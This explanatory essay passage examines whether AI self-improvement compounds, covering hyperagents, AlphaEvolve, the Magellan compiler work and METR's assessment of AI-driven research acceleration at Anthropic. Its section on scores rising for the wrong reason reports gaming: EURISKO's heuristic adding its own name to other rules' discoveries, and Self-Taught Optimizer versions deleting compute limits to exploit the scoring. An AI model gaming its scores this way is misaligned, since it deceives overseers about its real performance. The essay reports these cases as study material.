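The difference was clearer on two other tasks. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote the reward signals for training a simulated four-legged robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0 on both after 100 rounds. Hyperagents scored 0.710 on the papers and 0.372 on the robot, but only 0 and 0.213 when their meta agent stayed fixed. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to each task by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, and its difference from the full hyperagents wasn't statistically significant. Self-editing therefore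 seems to have replaced some human work without clearly improving on it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the improvers directly. They took hyperagents that had worked on papers and robots, and gave them the new job of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. For this test they froze the meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. The gain is the best agent's score minus the starting agent's, where the score is the proportion of grades that match those of human experts. To find out which part of the hyperagent mattered, they also carried over each part separately:

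| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Of these results, this one shows most clearly whether a program has become better at improving, because the starting task agent and the number of attempts are the same with or without the new meta agent. The experienced meta agents had built tools for tracking scores and a memory for what they had learned. One hyperagent stored a note that an earlier version judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that a later version was more balanced, and that the next should combine the two.

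The size of the gain is misleading, though. The starting agent scored 0 at grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, although the underlying model may have been able to grade some solutions correctly. The original meta agent usually failed to fix the format in 50 attempts. The experienced meta agents were new to the mathematics, but they came from runs that had already overcome the same kind of formatting failure in the paper-review task. The comparison would have been more informative if the starting agent had used the correct format.

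The advantage also nearly disappeared over a longer run. When the researchers unfroze the meta agents and allowed 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and inexperienced ones reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experienced ones had already reached 0.630 in the shorter test, with frozen meta agents. Their experience seems mostly to have helped them improve faster, rather than reach much higher scores.

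An improver could be getting better even while its scores level off, if equal skill brings smaller gains near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0 to 0.1. Hyperagents that began with a human-designed grader scoring 0.670 reached 0.700 after another 200 rounds, and the grader's accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

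Testing whether the improvements compound would require a second transfer. The researchers could give a new job to the meta agents that had gone through 200 rounds of grading and compare them with the meta agents from before those rounds. Zhang and colleagues report only the first transfer and write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the kinds of task, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

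Other researchers have changed different parts of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. This suits self-improvement better than the agent's own score, since an agent can score well and still produce poor successors. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with Gödel Agent, another system that can edit its own modification procedure. These systems give programs more ways to change themselves, but that alone isn't evidence that their gains grow from one generation to the next.

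### When the score rises for the wrong reason

A program may raise its score without getting better at its job. EURISKO gave every concept a worth between 0 and 1,000, and one of its first new heuristics quickly reached 999. Lenat couldn't see why it scored so high, so he watched it run. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Anyone looking only at the worths would have concluded that EURISKO had made a great advance.

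While developing the Self-Taught Optimizer, Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote the limits on computing into the improver's own instructions. Later versions of the improver removed those lines and tried to exploit the scoring, so the researchers moved the limits into the task description.

Scores can also be too high without any cheating. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on Polyglot gained 24 points on the 50 tasks the system used to choose between agents, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier. When a system picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, the winner has usually been lucky on some of them or adapted to that set.

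Testing on fresh tasks reveals this kind of error, which is another reason to compare improvers on them. Zhang and colleagues withheld their final test tasks from the hyperagents, but they caution that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it trains on.

Lenat found EURISKO's cheating hard to prevent, because its rules could change any safeguard he wrote into the ordinary code. He finally put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't modify it. The Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents likewise can't rewrite the tests that decide their scores. This makes a rising score easier to trust, but it also means people have to improve the tests when an agent learns to exploit them or becomes too capable for them.

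## Do AI systems that speed up their own development gain once or repeatedly?

In the experiments with self-editing agents, the language model that proposed the changes stayed the same. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind coding agent that uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the results. By contrast with the earlier agents, it sped up the training of a model it runs on, which makes it the closest modern counterpart of a compiler that compiles itself.

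### One per cent of the training time

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. A small program called a kernel does the multiplication on the chip. The matrices are too large for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into blocks, and its speed depends on how it divides them. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing them than the one human experts had designed.

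Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. A kernel that runs at 1.23 times its old speed takes about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5% of it. People sometimes misquote the 23% as the speedup for Gemini's training as a whole.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a part of a job takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

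    overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large *s* gets, the untouched share 1 − *p* still takes as long as before. Even if the kernel had taken no time, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5%. Repeating the same speedup also saves less time each time. If AlphaEvolve made the kernel another 23% faster, training time would fall by 0.8%, because the kernel now accounts for a smaller share of it.

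The new rule speeds up the multiplication without changing its result, apart from rounding. So Google gets the same Gemini model slightly sooner, and AlphaEvolve is no better at finding kernels, just as a self-compiled compiler emits the same code as before.

Unlike a compiler, Google can spend the saved time on more training and get a slightly better model. If AlphaEvolve's gains grow in proportion to the amount of training, which is a generous assumption, the feedback factor k is about 0.01, and a second round would add about a hundredth of a per cent. But a single kernel is a poor guide to everything AlphaEvolve might improve. Novikov and colleagues also report a more efficient way of scheduling work in Google's data centres and a simpler circuit for its AI chips. Many small gains like these can add up, but they compound only if they help produce a model that finds more of them.

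### New rules for an old compiler

AlphaEvolve has also been used to rewrite some of the rules that the LLVM compiler follows when deciding what to optimize (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026, *Magellan*). The main target was inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This saves the work of making the call and often allows further optimizations, but the copies can make the program larger. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best set of calls to inline in a large program, so LLVM relies on rules of thumb that its developers have refined over decades.

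Magellan has a language model write a new rule in C++, rebuilds the compiler with it, compiles a large program and measures the result. A separate tuner adjusts the numbers in the rule. LLVM checks whether each inlining decision is legal before consulting the rule, so even a bad rule can't make the compiler's output incorrect.

When the goal was a small program, the search started from a rule that never inlines anything. After a day and a half, it found a rule that made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The new rule is 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. On more than ten other programs, it reduced size by 8.79% on average, about the same as the 8.52% from a neural network that LLVM can already use to decide what to inline.

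Unlike self-compilation, Magellan improves code quality. It could do so because people had told it what they wanted from the output and how to measure it.

Making programs faster proved harder. Chen and colleagues used Clang as the test program, so they sought a rule that would make the compiler itself faster. The baseline already used profile-guided and link-time optimization.

| Language model | Starting rule | Result against LLVM's own rule |
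|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never inline | levelled off at 2.4% slower after 60 rounds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | never inline | failed to beat it in 100 rounds, about a week |
| Gemini 3 Pro | best rule from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61% faster |

The newer model got past the point where the older one had stopped, which a faster copy of the same compiler could never do. But a slightly faster Clang did not contribute to Google's development of the newer model. The last run also built on the search that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already done, so the model wasn't the only difference.

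Magellan's gain of 0.61% is small, but so is the usual rate of progress. In the LLVM comparison described earlier, ten years of human work made a library about 13% faster, or roughly 1.2% a year. By this rough measure, Magellan's gain equals about six months of human progress.

The feedback would be more direct in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, because a better XLA could speed up the training of AI models. Chen and colleagues report preliminary results for XLA. Magellan's rules for choosing among equivalent versions of a computation were 7% better than hand-designed ones. On the task of dividing a model's work among many chips, Magellan did about as well as the top entries in a contest. Neither result measures how much faster a model trains.

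### From 3 times to 52 times

Anthropic tests every new Claude model on the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

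These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. But they come close to the test of giving successive improvers the same fresh target, and the later model is clearly better at this job.

But the test doesn't show what made it better. Anthropic's researchers designed each model, and they had more computing power for the later ones. To attribute the improvement to feedback, one would have to know how good Mythos Preview would have been without earlier Claude models' help.

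The 52-fold figure also depends heavily on the starting code. After the speedup, the code takes 1.9% of its original time, so by Amdahl's law every part that took more than 1.9% must have changed, which means there was a lot to improve throughout. Anthropic warns against treating the figure as a speedup for real training runs and recommends comparing models instead.

Code that people have already optimized is a harder test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had together made the training 33 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, roughly estimated that each additional 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours of work.

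METR then gave six AI models a version that already included most of these improvements, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions. They aren't the newest models, but the gap between their results and the 52-fold speedup is large enough to suggest that much of it comes from the starting code.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. Using the same agent on the same algorithm again is like running a compiler on itself a second time, because the easy improvements have already been made. A more capable agent will find more improvements, but an agent's initial gains are little evidence of whether those improvements help to build a more capable agent.

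### How much of the work has sped up?

Training code is only one part of AI research, so Amdahl's law applies to the whole company too. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that in the second quarter its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code. People at the company now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is the limit that Amdahl's law predicts.

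Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. If every project needs the same amount of code as before, the researcher finishes projects 1.78 times as fast and writes 1.78 times as much code. But Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code, so they evidently put more code into each project.

In July, METR (2026) used formulas from economics in which additional code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The simplest formula multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other versions give between 2.33 and 2.91, with the lower values for a case where AI mostly speeds up less important code. All these estimates assume that AI helps only with code, which would make them too low. They also assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, so they are too high if Claude writes longer programs to do the same thing.

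Employees give larger numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let people produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, twice what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort.

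The estimated gain also depends on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but increasing the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value when the additional tasks are minor.

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads, with people supervising only the general direction. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. It measures who leads the work, not how quickly the work gets done. Even if the work Claude now leads had previously taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times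 as fast. Any further speedup has to come from AI's help with the rest of the research.

Most of what remains is choosing what to work on. In one test, Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, acting as judge with knowledge of how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. When Anthropic instead selected moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

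AI agents do much better once people have chosen the problem. Anthropic gave a team of agents the open question of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had written the scoring.

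Anthropic argues that progress would still compound even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, because people could spend nearly all their time on that small part of the work while Claude did the rest. This argument supports a large gain but not a compounding one, because the work left to people would still limit the pace unless it kept shrinking.

### Twice the pace

The most direct evidence on the whole loop comes from measuring how fast the models improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

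Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached this threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate, at least on well-defined tasks.

METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. When scores are plotted over time, a straight line means steady progress and a steeper line means faster progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the line has been 1.9 times as steep as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes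 about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean its models have improved less since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

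The estimate also depends on the chosen starting date. In a similar calculation for Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic found that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, a few months later. A few very good models at the end of a short series can make the slope look very steep.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also pointed out that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, too, which would make the later rate look faster.

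The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI raises this to 1.9 times.

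Employees can feel much faster even if the company as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.9. If half of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't speed up, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to verify. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the public still has to take its judgement of 80% largely on trust.

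Anthropic changed its assessment five days after the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. METR had already judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by July.

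### A step up or a steepening slope?

Even if progress has doubled and AI is the main cause, it doesn't follow that the gains compound. A one-time improvement in research tools also raises the rate of progress for a while. Imagine two companies whose progress over four quarters is, compared with the old rate:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
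| Fading | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Compounding | 1.3 | 1.65 | 2.05 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Suppose two AI systems each make nearly two years' progress in one year, but the first is slowing to its old rate while the second keeps getting faster. We can't tell them apart from their average progress over the year.

The published estimates rose during the autumn. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) lists a speedup of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from that for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. METR explained that its figure was higher than the 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. If the pace had been constant since October 2025, adding newer models should on average have left the estimate unchanged, so the rise is some evidence that the pace is still increasing.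 The evidence is weak because all three figures fall within or at the edge of METR's confidence interval.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If progress instead stays at a constant 1.9 times the old rate, the coming year would bring only about two more years' worth of the old progress.

Predicting whether the gains compound requires knowing how strong the feedback is. The approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its economists summarized in a July note for METR (2026), is to break the loop into separate effects and estimate each one. Suppose a 10% rise in model capability makes research 5% faster, and the extra research raises capability by another 4%. The first round of feedback has then returned 40% of the original gain, and each later round adds less.

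The economists are least certain about how more capable models affect the rate at which algorithms improve, and they call their numbers a loose first draft. They list several reasons an acceleration might not last, such as a shortage of data or computing power, or skills that help with AI research but nothing else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

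Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. If this measure of strength works roughly like the feedback factor k, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2, no higher than for Yudkowsky's compiler that runs out of time, whose gains soon levelled off.

One of Naam's supporting arguments now looks weaker. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's data from unreleased models now suggests that it was, at least at Anthropic. His estimate of the feedback is harder to dismiss, because progress can accelerate without a strong feedback loop. People may have built much better models by using more computing power, and those models may have sped up research without contributing much to their own successors.

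Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes another sceptical argument, by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because in the growth equation used earlier, progress still accelerates as long as λ is larger than β.

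The same article reports the opposite view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In mathematics, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years by combining great persistence with many neglected easy ideas. If he is right, AI could soon make much faster progress on AI research too. But one would also expect a stock of neglected easy ideas before a large one-time gain.

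### Would the computers run out?

Estimates of r, the returns to research, fall on both sides of 1 partly because researchers disagree about what counts as research. The growth equation allows one to estimate r from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while the amount of research grew, then the growing research must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives

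    r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research

with both rates in doublings per year. Suppose software has become three times as efficient every year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If research means people, and their number has grown by 50% a year, research has doubled about 0.6 times a year, so r is 2.7.

But researchers also need computers for their experiments, and the supply of computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the computing power used for experiments grew at that rate, total research input grew faster than the number of researchers, and the same progress in software represents a smaller return on that input.

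There is a second effect, the one in Whitfill and Wu's model, where only the labour part of the research feeds back. The table applies both effects to the same invented history:

| Share of research input that comes from computers | r | Effective ratio when AI supplies only the labour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Growth accelerates when the last column is above 1. Every row in this example has the same record of progress, but the result switches between accelerating and not accelerating when computers make up about 37% of the research input. An estimate of r is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it treats computers.

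People who expect an explosion reply that better software lets the same machines run more experiments. If a more efficient algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, they can run twice as many. This works for discoveries that researchers can make with small models, but not for ideas that must be tested on a model as large as the company can build, because such an experiment will always take up a large share of the company's computers.

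The evidence from inside Anthropic doesn't settle whether the gains repeat. METR found no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The public can't judge the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

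Anthropic's supply of computers was also growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it didn't find that the acceleration would have happened without any growth. In the economists' models, an intelligence explosion has to continue on a fixed stock of computers, and no AI company has tested whether it would. Anthropic expects that if AI could build its own successors, the pace would depend largely on the available computing power. Progress could still be fast as long as someone kept building data centres, but software alone wouldn't sustain it.

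The length of each round also matters. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every month or two. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and that the company decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research.

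The wait would limit the loop to 26 rounds a year, even if training took no time, provided Anthropic keeps to it. Amodei also asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading AI company, which would allow four to six rounds a year. He said AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.
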